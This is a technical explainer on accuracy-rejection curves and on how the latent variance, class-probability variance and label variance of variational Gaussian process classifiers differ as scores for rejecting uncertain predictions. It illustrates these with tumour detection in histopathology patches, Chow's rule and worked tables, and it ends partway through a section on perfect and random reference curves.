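# Rejecting uncertain predictions: accuracy-rejection curves and the calibration of variational Gaussian process classifiers

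## What a variational Gaussian process classifier says about its own uncertainty

A probabilistic classifier gives each input a probability for every possible label, rather than a single label as an ordinary classifier does. A user can then sort the predictions by certainty, keep the most certain ones and pass the rest to a person. Researchers call this selective classification, or classification with a reject option. An accuracy-rejection curve shows how well this works by plotting accuracy on the predictions the user keeps against the rejection rate, which is the share of predictions the user declines. The curve rises when the declined predictions contain more than their share of the mistakes.

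Gaussian process classifiers are useful for rejecting uncertain predictions because they give each prediction a variance as well as a probability. On large data sets, most people use the variational version. They often describe its variance as well calibrated, commonly because the accuracy-rejection curve rises. Judging that claim requires knowing what the variance measures, and "predictive variance" can refer to three different numbers.

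### A case from pathology

Zheng, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Bayesian Gaussian Process Classification for Cancer Histopathology*, built classifiers that detect metastatic breast cancer in images of tissue. Their data are square patches, 96 pixels on a side, each labelled for whether it contains tumour. One data set, PCam, has 327,680 patches. The other, CAMELYON17-WILDS, takes its training patches from three hospitals and its test patches from a fourth. Tissue preparation, staining and scanners differ between hospitals, and a classifier can lose accuracy at a new site with no visible sign. A missed tumour can delay treatment, and a false alarm causes distress and needless expense, so a pathologist has good reason to want a classifier that refers the patches it is most likely to get wrong.

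The Gaussian process in this case works on numbers derived from each image patch by Phikon, a neural network already trained on about 40 million histopathology images, rather than on raw pixels. Phikon converts each patch into 768 numbers, which are then compressed to 512. Here x is the list of 512 numbers and y is the label, which is +1 for tumour and −1 for no tumour.

### From a latent function to a label

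A Gaussian process classifier relates x to y through a real-valued function f. Statisticians call f the latent function because the training data contain labels but not values of f. Tumour is very likely where f(x) is large and positive, very unlikely where it is large and negative, and about as likely as not where it is near zero.

The model starts from a prior, a probability distribution over functions that describes what f might look like before any labels come in. A Gaussian process is a distribution of this kind under which the values of f at any finite set of inputs follow a joint normal distribution. Its mean is usually zero. Its covariances come from a kernel, a function k(x, x′) that measures how similar two inputs are. Zheng and colleagues use

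k(x, x′) = v · exp(−‖x − x′‖² / 2ℓ²)

where v is the amplitude, meaning the prior variance of f at any single input, and ℓ is the lengthscale. Two nearly identical patches have a covariance close to v, so a label on one is strong evidence about the other. Two patches several lengthscales apart have a covariance close to zero, and a label on one has almost no bearing on the other. Filippone and Girolami (2013), in *Pseudo-Marginal Bayesian Inference for Gaussian Processes*, also describe a kernel with a separate lengthscale for each coordinate of x, which lets the data settle which coordinates matter.

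A link function then converts f(x) into a probability. The two usual choices are the logistic function, 1/(1 + e^(−f)), and the probit, Φ(f), where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. For example, Φ(0) is 0.5, Φ(1) is 0.84 and Φ(2) is 0.98. *Bayesian Classification With Gaussian Processes* (Williams and Barber, 1998), an early treatment of the subject, uses the logistic function. The main reason to prefer the probit is that it makes some later integrals exact.

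GPflow's *Basic (binary) GP classification model*, a tutorial for a Python library, describes how the model generates data. The model draws one function f from the Gaussian process, squashes its values into the range from 0 to 1, and uses the result at each input as the probability for a random binary label. A label is therefore uncertain both because we don't know f exactly and because the label would still be random if we did.

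### Why the posterior has no closed form

Training means working backwards from the labels to f. Bayes' rule gives the posterior, which is the distribution over f once the N training labels are in:

p(f | y) ∝ N(f | 0, K) × Φ(y₁f₁) × Φ(y₂f₂) × … × Φ(y_N f_N)

Here fₙ is the value of f at training patch n, and K is the N × N matrix of kernel values between training patches. In regression with normal noise, each factor after the prior would be a bell curve in fₙ. A product of bell curves is another bell curve, so we could compute the posterior exactly. Φ(yₙfₙ) instead rises from 0 to 1 and levels off, so the posterior is not a bell curve. With a single training patch that shows tumour, the factor Φ(f₁) lowers the left side of the prior's bell curve, which leaves the posterior skewed to the right. With thousands of patches, the posterior is skewed in many directions, and the constant that makes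 it integrate to one is an N-dimensional integral with no closed form.

Practical methods therefore use approximations. Williams and Barber used Laplace's approximation, which centers a normal distribution on the peak of the posterior and matches the posterior's curvature there. Sampling methods draw functions from the posterior itself but usually require more computation. *Approximations for Binary Gaussian Process Classification* (Nickisch and Rasmussen) compares many of the alternatives, and *Gaussian Processes for Machine Learning* (Rasmussen and Williams, 2006) gives the standard textbook account.

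The size of the training set is a separate obstacle. PCam has 262,144 training patches, and Zheng and colleagues point out that a dense factorisation of K would need about 550 gigabytes of storage. The computing time grows with the cube of the number of patches.

### The variational approximation and its lower bound

Hensman, Matthews and Ghahramani (2014), in *Scalable Variational Gaussian Process Classification*, deal with both obstacles together. They introduce M inducing points, which are extra inputs that need not coincide with any training patch, and write u for the values of f at those inputs. The idea is that a few hundred well-placed values of f can stand in for the whole training set, because the kernel can be used to interpolate f elsewhere. They approximate the posterior over u with a multivariate normal distribution q(u), with mean vector μ and covariance matrix S, and use the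 same interpolation for the rest of f.

That leaves μ and S to choose. Variational inference treats the choice as an optimisation problem: find the q that lies closest to the true posterior. The measure of closeness is the Kullback-Leibler divergence from q to the posterior, a number that is zero when two distributions coincide and positive otherwise. Nobody can compute this divergence directly, since it involves the very posterior that is out of reach. But it equals the gap between log p(y), the log of the probability that the model assigns to the training labels, and a lower bound that a computer can evaluate:

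log p(y) ≥ Σₙ E[log p(yₙ | fₙ)] − KL[q(u) ‖ p(u)]

For a given kernel, log p(y) is a fixed number, so raising the bound closes the gap.

The sum on the right measures fit. For each training patch, it takes the log probability of the true label, averaged over the distribution of fₙ under q. This average is higher when fₙ has the correct sign, and higher still when fₙ has little spread, because log Φ is concave. The last term, the divergence from q(u) to the prior p(u), counteracts this by penalizing q(u) for moving away from the prior or having very low variance. The classifier's variance is a compromise between the two terms, and it can be too small.

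Each average in the sum is a one-dimensional integral, computed by quadrature, which is a weighted sum over a few well-chosen points. An optimiser then follows the gradient of the bound to adjust μ, S, the positions of the inducing points and the kernel's parameters. Because the fit term is a plain sum over patches, a small random batch is enough to estimate it at each step. Hensman and colleagues trained a classifier this way to separate odd from even handwritten digits, using 60,000 training images, batches of 10 and 200 inducing points. It reached 97.8% accuracy on held-out images. They also fitted a classifier of flight delays to records of 5.9 million flights. On a small two-dimensional test problem, the optimiser moved the inducing points towards the boundary between the classes, and 16 of them gave a nearly optimal solution. Zheng and colleagues used 512 inducing points for the variational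 classifier in their tissue experiments.

### The prediction for a new patch

Let x* be a new patch. Collect the kernel values between x* and the M inducing points in a vector k*, and the kernel values among the inducing points in a matrix K_M. The interpolation weights are a = K_M⁻¹k*. Under the approximation, f(x*) has a normal distribution with mean and variance

m = aᵀμ

s² = k(x*, x*) − aᵀK_M a + aᵀS a

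These are the latent mean and the latent variance. The formula for s² starts with the prior variance, subtracts the variance that knowing u exactly would remove, and adds back the part that remains because u is uncertain.

A patch that resembles none of the inducing points has weights near zero, so m is close to 0 and s² is close to the amplitude v. This means s² largely measures how far a patch lies from where the training data constrained the function. Its scale is not universal, because the amplitude differs between models. In GPflow's tutorial, the optimiser settles on an amplitude of about 33 for a toy problem with 50 points, while Zheng and colleagues fix it at 1 in the sampling method they compare with the variational one. A latent variance of 3 would be small in the toy model but impossible in the other, where it cannot exceed 1.

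To get a class probability, one averages Φ(f) over the normal distribution of f(x*). With the probit link this average has an exact value, which Filippone and Girolami give as

p = Φ(m / √(1 + s²))

Labelling a case "tumour" with probability Φ(f) is the same as drawing standard normal noise and choosing that label if the noise falls below f. Since f is normal with mean m and variance s², f minus the noise is normal with mean m and variance s² + 1, so it is positive with probability Φ(m/√(1 + s²)). The logistic link has no such closed form, so Zheng and colleagues average the logistic function over 1,000 posterior draws.

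If the model had no uncertainty about f at a patch with m = 1, s² would be 0 and the probability of tumour would be Φ(1) = 0.84. If s² is 3, the probability is Φ(1/√(1 + 3)) = Φ(0.5) = 0.69, which is closer to one half because the model is uncertain about f.

The latent variance s² never changes the predicted label, because the predicted probability is above 0.5 exactly when the latent mean m is above 0. A classifier could therefore have every latent variance wrong and still have the same accuracy on the full test set. An error in s² matters only when someone uses s² to state a probability or to decide which predictions to reject.

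### Three numbers with one name

"Predictive variance" may mean the latent variance s², which is the spread of f(x*) on its own unbounded scale.

Uncertainty may also mean the variance of the class probability. Each function that the posterior allows gives its own probability of tumour, Φ(f), and the variance of these probabilities is E[Φ(f)²] − p², where the expectation is over the normal distribution of f. This variance measures how much the stated probability would change if the true function were known.

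The remaining meaning is the variance of the label. The label is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, with 0 replacing −1 here as the code for "no tumour". Its variance is p(1 − p), which depends only on p and is largest, at 0.25, when p = 0.5.

The label variance contains the variance of the class probability as a part. By the law of total variance,

p(1 − p) = E[Φ(f)(1 − Φ(f))] + Var[Φ(f)]

The first term on the right is the label variance that would remain if f were known. The second comes from not knowing f. For the patch with m = 1 and s² = 3, the terms are 0.101 and 0.112, so knowing f exactly would remove a little over half of the total label variance of 0.213.

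Four imaginary patches show how far the three numbers can part company:

| Latent mean m | Latent variance s² | Class probability p | Variance of the class probability | Label variance p(1 − p) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.84 | 0 | 0.133 |
| 1 | 3 | 0.69 | 0.112 | 0.213 |
| 3 | 3 | 0.93 | 0.027 | 0.062 |
| 0 | 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.014 | 0.250 |

For the patch with m = 0, the training data show that f is close to zero, and similar patches are tumour about half the time. This patch has nearly the lowest latent variance in the table and the highest label variance. The patch with m = 3 ties for the highest latent variance, but its mean is so far from zero that the prediction is 93% certain, and its label variance is the lowest of the four. If a pathologist could read only one patch, ranking by s² would select a different one than ranking by p(1 − p), however the tie in s² was broken.

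Software usually returns the label variance when a user asks for the variance of a prediction. In GPflow, `predict_f` returns the mean and variance of the latent function, and `predict_y` returns the mean and variance of the held-out label. For two classes and a probit link, `predict_y` computes p from the formula above and returns p and p − p². An early version of GPflow, by Svensson, Hensman and colleagues (2016), already defined predictive variance for likelihoods in general as the variance of y with f averaged out. GPyTorch, a similar library for PyTorch, converts m and s² into a coin-toss distribution with probability Φ(m/√(1 + s²)), whose variance is again p(1 − p).

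GPy, an older library, uses the same formula for the probability but returns "not a number" in place of the predictive variance. scikit-learn's *GaussianProcessClassifier* returns class probabilities, and since version 1.7 it has also offered the latent mean and variance for two-class problems. That variance comes from Laplace's approximation with a logistic link, so it is not evidence about variational classifiers.

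None of these functions returns the variance of the class probability. A user can estimate it by drawing values of f from the normal distribution with mean m and variance s², putting each through Φ and taking the variance of the results. A plot captioned "accuracy against predictive variance" is hard to interpret unless the reader knows which function produced the numbers. If the axis shows the second output of `predict_y`, the plot contains no information about s² beyond its effect on p.

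### Ranking and calibration

Any of the three numbers can serve as an uncertainty score, which orders predictions from most to least certain. Ranking is how well the score assigns higher uncertainty to wrong predictions than to right ones. Calibration is how closely predicted probabilities match observed frequencies. For example, a calibrated classifier is right on 80% of the predictions it makes at 80% confidence.

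Suppose a fault in the fitting procedure made every latent variance ten times too large but left the latent means unchanged. The patch with m = 1 and s² = 3 would now have s² = 30, and its predicted probability of tumour would fall from 0.69 to 0.57. Probabilities across the test set would also move towards 0.5, so if they had matched the observed frequencies before, they no longer would. But the order of the patches by s² would not change. A hospital that sent the 10% of patches with the highest s² to a pathologist would send the same patches, and accuracy on the rest would stay the same. So if accuracy rises when the hospital drops the high-variance predictions, that is evidence that the variances rank the patches usefully, but not that their size is correct.

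## Choosing the uncertainty score: variance or class probability

The latent variance, the variance of the class probability and the label variance can rank predictions differently, and the right choice depends on the purpose of rejection. Most users want fewer mistakes among the predictions they keep, and the best score for that is the probability that a prediction is wrong. For two classes, this is the smaller of p and 1 − p, where p is the class probability. The latent variance does not measure this probability, and rejecting by it can leave a higher error rate than keeping every prediction.

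### Chow's rule

C. K. Chow published the basic rejection rule in 1957 and analysed it further in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970). Suppose that a wrong label incurs a loss of 1 and a rejection incurs a fixed loss c. The expected loss from keeping a prediction is then its conditional error, the probability that the label is wrong given the input. To minimise expected loss, we reject exactly those predictions whose conditional error exceeds c. If the loss from a pathologist's review is a fifth of the loss from a mistake, c is 0.2, and a hospital keeps the predictions for patches whose probability of tumour is above 0.8 or below 0.2.

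The same reasoning works when some mistakes are worse than others. The user replaces the conditional error with the conditional risk, which is the expected loss of the label given the input. Suppose a missed tumour has a loss of 10 and a false alarm has a loss of 1. A patch with a 5% probability of tumour has an expected loss of 0.5 if the classifier labels it "no tumour" and 0.95 if it labels it "tumour", so the classifier should choose "no tumour", with a conditional risk of 0.5. A patch with a 90% probability of tumour, labelled "tumour", has a conditional risk of 0.1. The hospital should therefore send the 5% patch to a pathologist first, even though its label is less likely to be wrong.

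Chow also found that the error rate can be computed from the rejection rates alone. When a hospital raises the threshold from 0.10 to 0.11, it also accepts predictions whose conditional error lies between those values. If these make up 2% of all patches, they add a little over 0.2 percentage points to the share of patches that the classifier gets wrong. Adding up such steps gives the whole error rate without any labels, but only if the classifier's stated probabilities are calibrated.

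Costs are often hard to set because a pathologist's time and a missed tumour have no common unit. A hospital may find it easier to fix the error rate it will tolerate or the workload its pathologists can take on. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2021) treats both cases using coverage, the share of predictions kept, and selective risk, the average cost of those predictions. When every mistake costs 1, selective risk is the error rate among the predictions kept. The bounded-error version maximises coverage while holding selective risk below a target, and the bounded-coverage version minimises selective risk while holding coverage above a target. The paper proves that the best policy in both versions is to put a threshold on the conditional risk, as in Chow's version.

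Suppose a hospital keeps a prediction with a 30% chance of error and rejects one with a 10% chance. Swapping them lowers the selective risk without changing coverage, so the original policy was not the best one. The hospital can keep swapping until every prediction it keeps is at least as safe as every prediction it rejects, which amounts to a threshold on the probability of error. If the hospital has a fixed error target instead, each swap leaves room to keep more predictions without exceeding the target.

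In the bounded-error version, the threshold on individual predictions is usually higher than the target error rate, because the target applies to the average. Suppose 80 patches each have a 1% chance of error and many others have a 15% chance. A hospital that tolerates a 5% error rate can keep the 80 safer patches and 32 of the others, because it then expects 0.8 + 4.8 = 5.6 errors in 112 patches. Any 32 will do, and the policy in the proof picks at random among such ties.

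Only the order of the predictions matters in these arguments. Franc and colleagues therefore define a "proper uncertainty score" as any number that is always larger for the input with the larger conditional risk. For two classes and equal costs, the smaller of p and 1 − p is such a score if p is correct. With a probit link, it gives the same order as the quantity

|m| / √(1 + s²)

with the smallest values rejected first. Filippone and Girolami follow this practice when they compare Gaussian process classifiers. They abstain wherever p lies within some distance of one half, and then vary the distance.

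### Two predictions that the scores rank differently

For one hypothetical patch, prediction A has a latent mean of 0.1 and variance of 0.05. Its probability of tumour is Φ(0.1/√1.05) = 0.54, so the label "tumour" has a 46% chance of being wrong. For another, prediction B has a latent mean of 3 and variance of 2. Its probability of tumour is Φ(3/√3) = 0.96, so the same label has a 4% chance of being wrong.

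A user who rejects by latent variance drops B first, because its variance is 2 and A's is 0.05, and keeps A, whose prediction is barely better than chance. If a batch has 100 patches like A and 100 like B, the classifier gets about 75% of them right without rejection. When a pathologist has time to read 100 patches, accuracy on the rest falls to 54% if the hospital sends the ones with the highest latent variance, and rises to 96% if it sends the ones with p closest to one half.

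Ranking by class probability accounts for the latent variance. If B had the same mean and no latent variance, its chance of error would be Φ(−3), or about 0.13%. Its latent variance of 2 makes an error about thirty times as likely. The class probability p reflects the variance exactly to the extent that it affects the chance of error, and at a latent mean of 3 even a large variance leaves that chance small.

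### Where the two scores agree and where they part

Many people learn to trust the latent variance from plots in which it rises away from the training data. There the two scores do agree. Consider a model with an amplitude of 4 and a single inducing point, where the variational approximation puts f at 3 with a variance of 0.1. Let r be the correlation under the prior between f at a new patch and f at the inducing point. The formulas for the latent mean and variance then reduce to m = 3r and s² = 4(1 − r²) + 0.1r². As the patch moves away, r falls from 1 to 0:

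| Correlation r | Latent mean | Latent variance | Chance of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0 | 0.10 | 0.2% |
| 0.8 | 2.4 | 1.50 | 6% |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 3.03 | 23% |
| 0.2 | 0.6 | 3.84 | 39% |
| 0 | 0 | 4.00 | 50% |

Both scores rise at every step, so a user would reject a patch far from the data on either one.

This agreement depends on the prior mean being zero. Some models include a constant mean fit to the data, for instance because one class is more common. If that constant is 2 and the amplitude is 1, the probability of tumour far from all the data is Φ(2/√2) = 0.92. A hospital that rejects by class probability would keep a patch there, although nothing in the training data resembles it. The 92% is right on average if new patches have the same mix of classes as the training set, but it contains no information about this particular patch. The latent variance is high for such a patch,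 so rejecting by variance can catch it.

Where the classes overlap in a region with plenty of training data, the latent variance is small but p is near one half, so the two scores disagree. Prediction A comes from such a region. More training patches reduce the latent variance further, but the classifier still gets about half of the patches there wrong. The latent variance therefore tends to be a worse guide to errors as the training set grows, because a larger share of the remaining errors comes from overlap.

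People read the latent variance as confidence in the label. *Introducing ARTMO's Machine-Learning Classification Algorithms Toolbox* (Aghababaei, Ebrahimi and colleagues, 2022) uses ARTMO, a free toolbox for analysing satellite images, to map four types of vegetation in a watershed in southwest Iran. Of 21 classifiers trained on 70% of 300 labelled points and tested on the rest, a Gaussian process classifier did best, with 90% accuracy. It used Laplace's approximation rather than a variational one, but it also produces a latent variance, which the toolbox maps for every pixel.

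Aghababaei and colleagues interpret high variance as uncertain classification and low variance as confident classification. They also write that the variance map shows which regions the training data represent well and can guide the collection of new samples. The second interpretation is sound, because the latent variance measures distance from the training data. The first holds only to the extent that the pixels with high variance are also the ones the classifier gets wrong. The 90% accuracy doesn't test this, because it evaluates only the labels. Shrubs, grasses and mixtures of the two look similar from space in their study area, so many pixels may well be like prediction A, with low variance and a doubtful label.

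### Entropy, mutual information and the variance of the class probability

Papers on uncertainty often use scores from information theory instead. The entropy of the label, −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p), is 1 bit when p is one half and 0 when p is 0 or 1. Mutual information is this entropy minus the average entropy that would remain if the user knew f. It measures how much the user would learn about f from seeing the label.

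For two classes, the entropy, the label variance p(1 − p) and the chance of error all depend only on how far p is from one half, so they rank predictions in the same order and give the same accuracy-rejection curve. With three or more classes, the rankings can differ. Suppose one prediction assigns the classes probabilities of 0.5, 0.5 and 0, and another assigns 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. The first is more likely to be wrong (50% against 40%), but the second has higher entropy (1.37 bits against 1). If all mistakes count equally, Chow's rule rejects the first prediction before the second.

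In practice the difference may be small. Sale, Hofman and colleagues (2024), in *Label-wise Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification*, trained ensembles of five neural networks on CIFAR-10, a ten-class image dataset. They compared ordinary entropy with two scores that treat each class as a separate yes-or-no question and sum either the entropy or the variance over the classes. The three accuracy-rejection curves nearly coincided. But all three scores measure the uncertainty of the label as a whole, so the result does not show that a score like the latent variance would do as well.

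The variance of the class probability and the mutual information measure only the uncertainty that comes from not knowing f. Sale and colleagues explain both in terms of loss, the penalty for a prediction. Total uncertainty is the expected loss of the best prediction the user can make with current knowledge. Aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from noise in the labels, is the expected loss that would remain if the user knew the true probability of each label. Epistemic uncertainty is the difference between the two, the extra loss caused by limited knowledge. If the loss is the squared distance between the stated probability and the label, total uncertainty is the label variance and epistemic uncertainty is the variance of the class probability. They become the entropy and the mutual information when the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the true label.

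These two epistemic measures, variance and mutual information, can disagree. Suppose a model gives equal weight to two possible values for the probability of tumour, either 0.4 and 0.6 or 0.8 and 1.0. The variance is 0.01 in both cases because the gap is the same, but the mutual information rises from 0.03 bits in the first case to 0.11 in the second. *Second-Order Uncertainty Quantification* (Sale, Hofman and colleagues, 2023), an earlier paper by much the same team, treats this as a fault of mutual information, on the grounds that the epistemic uncertainty is the same in both cases. A defender could reply that the gap between 0.8 and 1.0 matters more to someone who faces a logarithmic loss, because a probability wrongly set at 1.0 can incur an infinite penalty. The disagreement is therefore about which loss the user faces.

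### Rejecting for lack of knowledge

Chow's rule counts every mistake against the classifier, including unavoidable ones. Franc and Paplham (2025), in *Epistemic Reject Option Prediction*, count only the avoidable part. They define the regret at an input as the classifier's expected loss minus that of an ideal predictor that knows the true relation between inputs and labels. If rejecting a prediction incurs a fixed loss δ and keeping it incurs its regret, the best policy is to reject when the expected regret exceeds δ. Their proof follows the same steps as the proof of Chow's rule, with regret in place of error. The expected regret equals the epistemic uncertainty.

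This gives the variance of the class probability and the mutual information a clear use, as they are the best scores for someone who wants to limit regret under squared loss or logarithmic loss. Franc and Paplham also work out the case in which each mistake costs 1. Total uncertainty is then the chance of error. Epistemic uncertainty is the average of the larger of Φ(f) and 1 − Φ(f), minus the larger of p and 1 − p. For predictions A and B the measures come out as follows:

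| Loss | Total, A | Total, B | Epistemic, A | Epistemic, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 for each mistake | 0.461 | 0.042 | 0.038 | 0.006 |
| Squared | 0.248 | 0.040 | 0.008 | 0.013 |
| Logarithmic (bits) | 0.996 | 0.250 | 0.022 | 0.112 |

Total uncertainty is much higher for A under every loss. B has the higher latent variance, and also the higher epistemic uncertainty under squared and logarithmic loss. But when the loss counts mistakes, A has the higher epistemic uncertainty, because the true f at A could easily be below zero, which would make "tumour" the worse label. The chance that f is below zero at B is under 2%. So even a user who cares only about avoidable mistakes should reject A first.

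Franc and Paplham tested their rule on artificial data. They drew a random cubic curve, added noise that varied along it, fitted a Bayesian model to training sets of different sizes and averaged the results over 3,000 trials. Rejecting by epistemic uncertainty gave the lowest regret at every size. With small training sets, rejecting by total uncertainty did almost as well, because most of the total was epistemic. With large sets, the gap between the two policies widened. The experiment is more a check on the theory than a test of its usefulness, because the fitted model had the correct form and performance was measured by regret. It also used regression rather than classification.

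A user may want to limit both mistakes and regret. Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty*, look for the policy that keeps the most predictions while the average risk and the average regret both stay under a limit. They prove that the best score is a weighted sum,

(1 − λ) × aleatoric + λ × epistemic

where λ lies between 1/2 and 1 and depends on the limits. At λ = 1/2 the two parts have equal weight, which gives the same order as total uncertainty and so the same policy as Chow's rule. At λ = 1 only the epistemic part counts.

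The sum comes from giving each limit a weight. Keeping a prediction uses up some of the risk limit in proportion to its total uncertainty, and some of the regret limit in proportion to its epistemic uncertainty. Total uncertainty includes the epistemic part, so the epistemic part is multiplied by the sum of both weights and the aleatoric part only by the risk weight. λ is therefore never below 1/2. Under squared loss, B would overtake A as the first prediction to reject only if λ were above about 0.98, which means the epistemic part would need roughly forty times the weight of the aleatoric part.

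The theorem concerns the true aleatoric and epistemic parts, which are usually unknown. Paplhám and colleagues estimated them from images that many people had labelled. CIFAR-10H, for example, has about fifty human labels for each of 10,000 photographs, and the share of people who chose each label stands in for its true probability. The researchers then ran fourteen methods of estimating uncertainty in neural networks and ranked them once by how little risk remained among the kept predictions and once by how little regret remained.

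On CIFAR-10H the two rankings had a correlation of 0.96, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. On Treeversity#6, a set of images of trees, the correlation was 0.25. When Paplhám and colleagues repeated the training from a different random start, the regret rankings from the two runs on Treeversity#6 had a correlation of 0.82, so unstable rankings do not explain the 0.25.

The difference seems to come from how much of the error was avoidable. On CIFAR-10H, regret made up about 69% of the risk, and the images with the most risk were almost exactly those with the most regret. The figure of 0.25 on Treeversity#6 is for networks trained on the full spread of people's labels. These networks had learned which images were ambiguous, and regret was only 23% of their remaining risk. When Paplhám and colleagues trained the networks on one label per image, regret was 59% of the risk and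 the correlation was 0.98. Most classifiers, including those for the tissue patches, learn from one label per input. So it may often matter little whether a user aims to limit risk or regret, provided the score estimates either one well. The latent variance may not meet this condition, because it estimates neither directly.

The ranking of methods by regret also depended on the loss. On CIFAR-10H, the rankings under any two of the three losses had correlations of only 0.25 to 0.44. The same effect reverses the order of A and B in the table above.

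In principle, a method that estimates both parts separately could do better by weighting them as the theorem recommends, but in practice the gain was small. On Treeversity#6 and Pig, the two data sets where risk and regret differed most clearly, the best weighted sum closed only 9% and 4% of the gap between the best single estimate and the ideal policy. All fourteen methods were for neural networks, so these results may not carry over to Gaussian processes, but they give no reason to expect that adding a separate variance term would improve much on the class probability.

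### When the estimated probabilities are wrong

*Multiple Reject Thresholds*, a paper from 2000, shows that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off between errors and rejections when the estimated probabilities contain errors. Suppose a classifier is overconfident only when it predicts a tumour, so that predictions made with 90% confidence are correct 80% of the time for "tumour" and 90% of the time for "no tumour". A hospital that rejects predictions whenever the stated chance of error is above 12% would keep both kinds, although the tumour predictions are wrong twice as often. The paper proposes a separate threshold for each class and reports an advantage for this rule in classifying remote-sensing images.

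An error in the latent variance can also change the ranking by class probability. Compare a patch with m = 1 and s² = 0.1 to one with m = 2 and s² = 2. Their chances of error are 17% and 12%, so the hospital should reject the first patch before the second. If every latent variance is ten times too large, the calculated chances become 24% and 33%, and the order reverses. The ranking by latent variance stays the same, which is an advantage, but that ranking may have been a poor guide to errors to begin with.

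Franc and colleagues suggest an uncertainty score that doesn't rely on the classifier's own probabilities. The user records the classifier's loss on a set of labelled examples, then fits a second model by least squares to predict the loss from the input. With unlimited data and a flexible enough model, the fitted value equals the conditional risk, so it ranks inputs correctly by risk even if the classifier's probabilities are badly wrong. The method needs labelled examples, preferably from outside the training set, because the classifier's losses on its own training data are likely to be too low.

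### When the rejected inputs will be relabelled

Rejection can also be used to select new training data. Suppose a hospital adds the pathologists' labels for rejected patches to the training set and retrains the classifier. It then has reason to prefer patches whose labels would be informative. Another label for prediction A would add very little, because the training data already show that such patches are tumour about half the time. The mutual information, which is the average information one label would give about f, is 0.022 bits at A and 0.112 bits at B, about five times as much. For this purpose, Aghababaei and colleagues suggest collecting new samples where the variance is high.

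Similarly, sending A to an expert gains little if the expert knows nothing beyond what the classifier's input contains. Someone who knew f exactly would still be wrong about 42% of the time, compared with the classifier's 46%. But label noise depends on the information available. The tumour classifier receives 512 numbers that summarise a small square of tissue, while a pathologist may be able to look at the rest of the slide. A patch to which the classifier gives a probability near 0.5 may be easy for the pathologist, and then Chow's rule is the better guide.

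The evidence for choosing new labels by epistemic uncertainty is weaker than the argument suggests. Paplhám and colleagues tested the ideal version of this method, using the true regret to pick which images to label next. On seven image datasets, including Treeversity#6, the retrained networks did about as well as with randomly chosen images, or worse. Choosing by true regret did beat random choice on a dataset of face photographs, where the task was to guess a person's age. But across all eight datasets, choosing by standard scores from the same network, such as the entropy of its prediction, generally gave more useful labels than choosing by true regret.

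This is probably because regret describes one input, whereas the value of a label depends on how it changes predictions everywhere else. A patch that resembles no others may have a high regret, but labelling it would improve the prediction for that patch and hardly any others. The ideal score is the expected fall in error over all inputs after retraining, but it usually takes too much computation because the model must be retrained for each candidate patch and each label it might receive.

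There is a stronger case for using the latent variance to detect changed inputs, such as slides from a new hospital. But success at one task is weak evidence of success at another. On CIFAR-10H, the ranking of the fourteen methods by regret correlated at only 0.18 with their ranking at detecting images from a similar but different data set, and at 0.04 for very different images. A hospital can use the class probability to choose which patches a pathologist reads, and the latent variance to detect tissue that the training set does not cover.

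## Building an accuracy-rejection curve step by step

To draw an accuracy-rejection curve, a user needs two facts about each prediction in a test set: its uncertainty score and whether its label was right. The procedure is short:

1. Run the trained classifier on labelled inputs that it did not see in training.
2. For each input, record the uncertainty score and whether the predicted label matches the true one.
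3. Sort the predictions from most to least certain.
4. Compute the accuracy of the whole set, which gives the point at a rejection rate of 0.
5. Drop the least certain prediction, recompute the accuracy of the rest, and repeat until one prediction remains.
6. Plot each accuracy against the share of predictions dropped.

After step 3, only the order of the scores matters, not their size. *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) points out that if no two scores are equal, the rejection rate moves in steps of 1/N for N predictions, so a test set of 10,000 gives 10,000 points.

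Step 1 is easy to get wrong. A curve drawn from training data looks too good because the classifier has already adjusted to those labels and makes too few errors on them. Inputs used to choose the kernel or the uncertainty score cause a milder version of the same problem. In *ShiftGuard*, a study of rejection on the CIFAR-10 photographs, Gogulapati (2026) split the images into six separate groups for tasks such as training, choosing when to stop and setting thresholds. The final results came from 10,000 images used for nothing else.

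### Ten predictions

Suppose a classifier labels ten patches, ranked from most to least certain, and gets the 4th, 8th and 10th wrong. The table also includes the two reference curves that belong on the same plot.

| Dropped | Kept | Prediction just dropped | Accuracy | Perfect ordering | Random order, on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | none | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| 1 | 9 | 10th, wrong | 77.8% | 77.8% | 70% |
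| 2 | 8 | 9th, right | 75% | 87.5% | 70% |
| 3 | 7 | 8th, wrong | 85.7% | 100% | 70% |
| 4 | 6 | 7th, right | 83.3% | 100% | 70% |
| 5 | 5 | 6th, right | 80% | 100% | 70% |
| 6 | 4 | 5th, right | 75% | 100% | 70% |
| 7 | 3 | 4th, wrong | 100% | 100% | 70% |
| 8 | 2 | 3rd, right | 100% | 100% | 70% |
| 9 | 1 | 2nd, right | 100% | 100% | 70% |

Rejecting a wrong prediction raises the accuracy on the remaining ones, and rejecting a right prediction lowers it, unless all the remaining predictions are right. A curve from real data is therefore jagged. With thousands of predictions, the individual steps are too small to see, and only the trend is visible.

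Once the user has dropped all ten, accuracy can't be computed, and conventions differ. *Accuracy-Rejection Curves (ARCs) for Comparing Classification Methods with a Reject Option* (Nadeem, Zucker and Hanczar, 2009) sets it to 100%, so all curves meet in the top right corner. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) sets it to 0. Gogulapati leaves it undefined, which seems best because the other two conventions add a point that contains no data. If a curve rises to 100% at the very end, the first convention may be the only reason.

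### The perfect and random curves

A perfect ordering ranks every wrong prediction as more uncertain than every correct one. If the accuracy without rejection is a, then accuracy at rejection rate r is a/(1 − r) until r reaches 1 − a, and 100% after that. In an example from *Bias-Reduced Uncertainty Estimation for Deep Neural Classifiers* (2018), a network is wrong on 29% of its test set, so the perfect curve reaches 100% accuracy once the user rejects those 29%.

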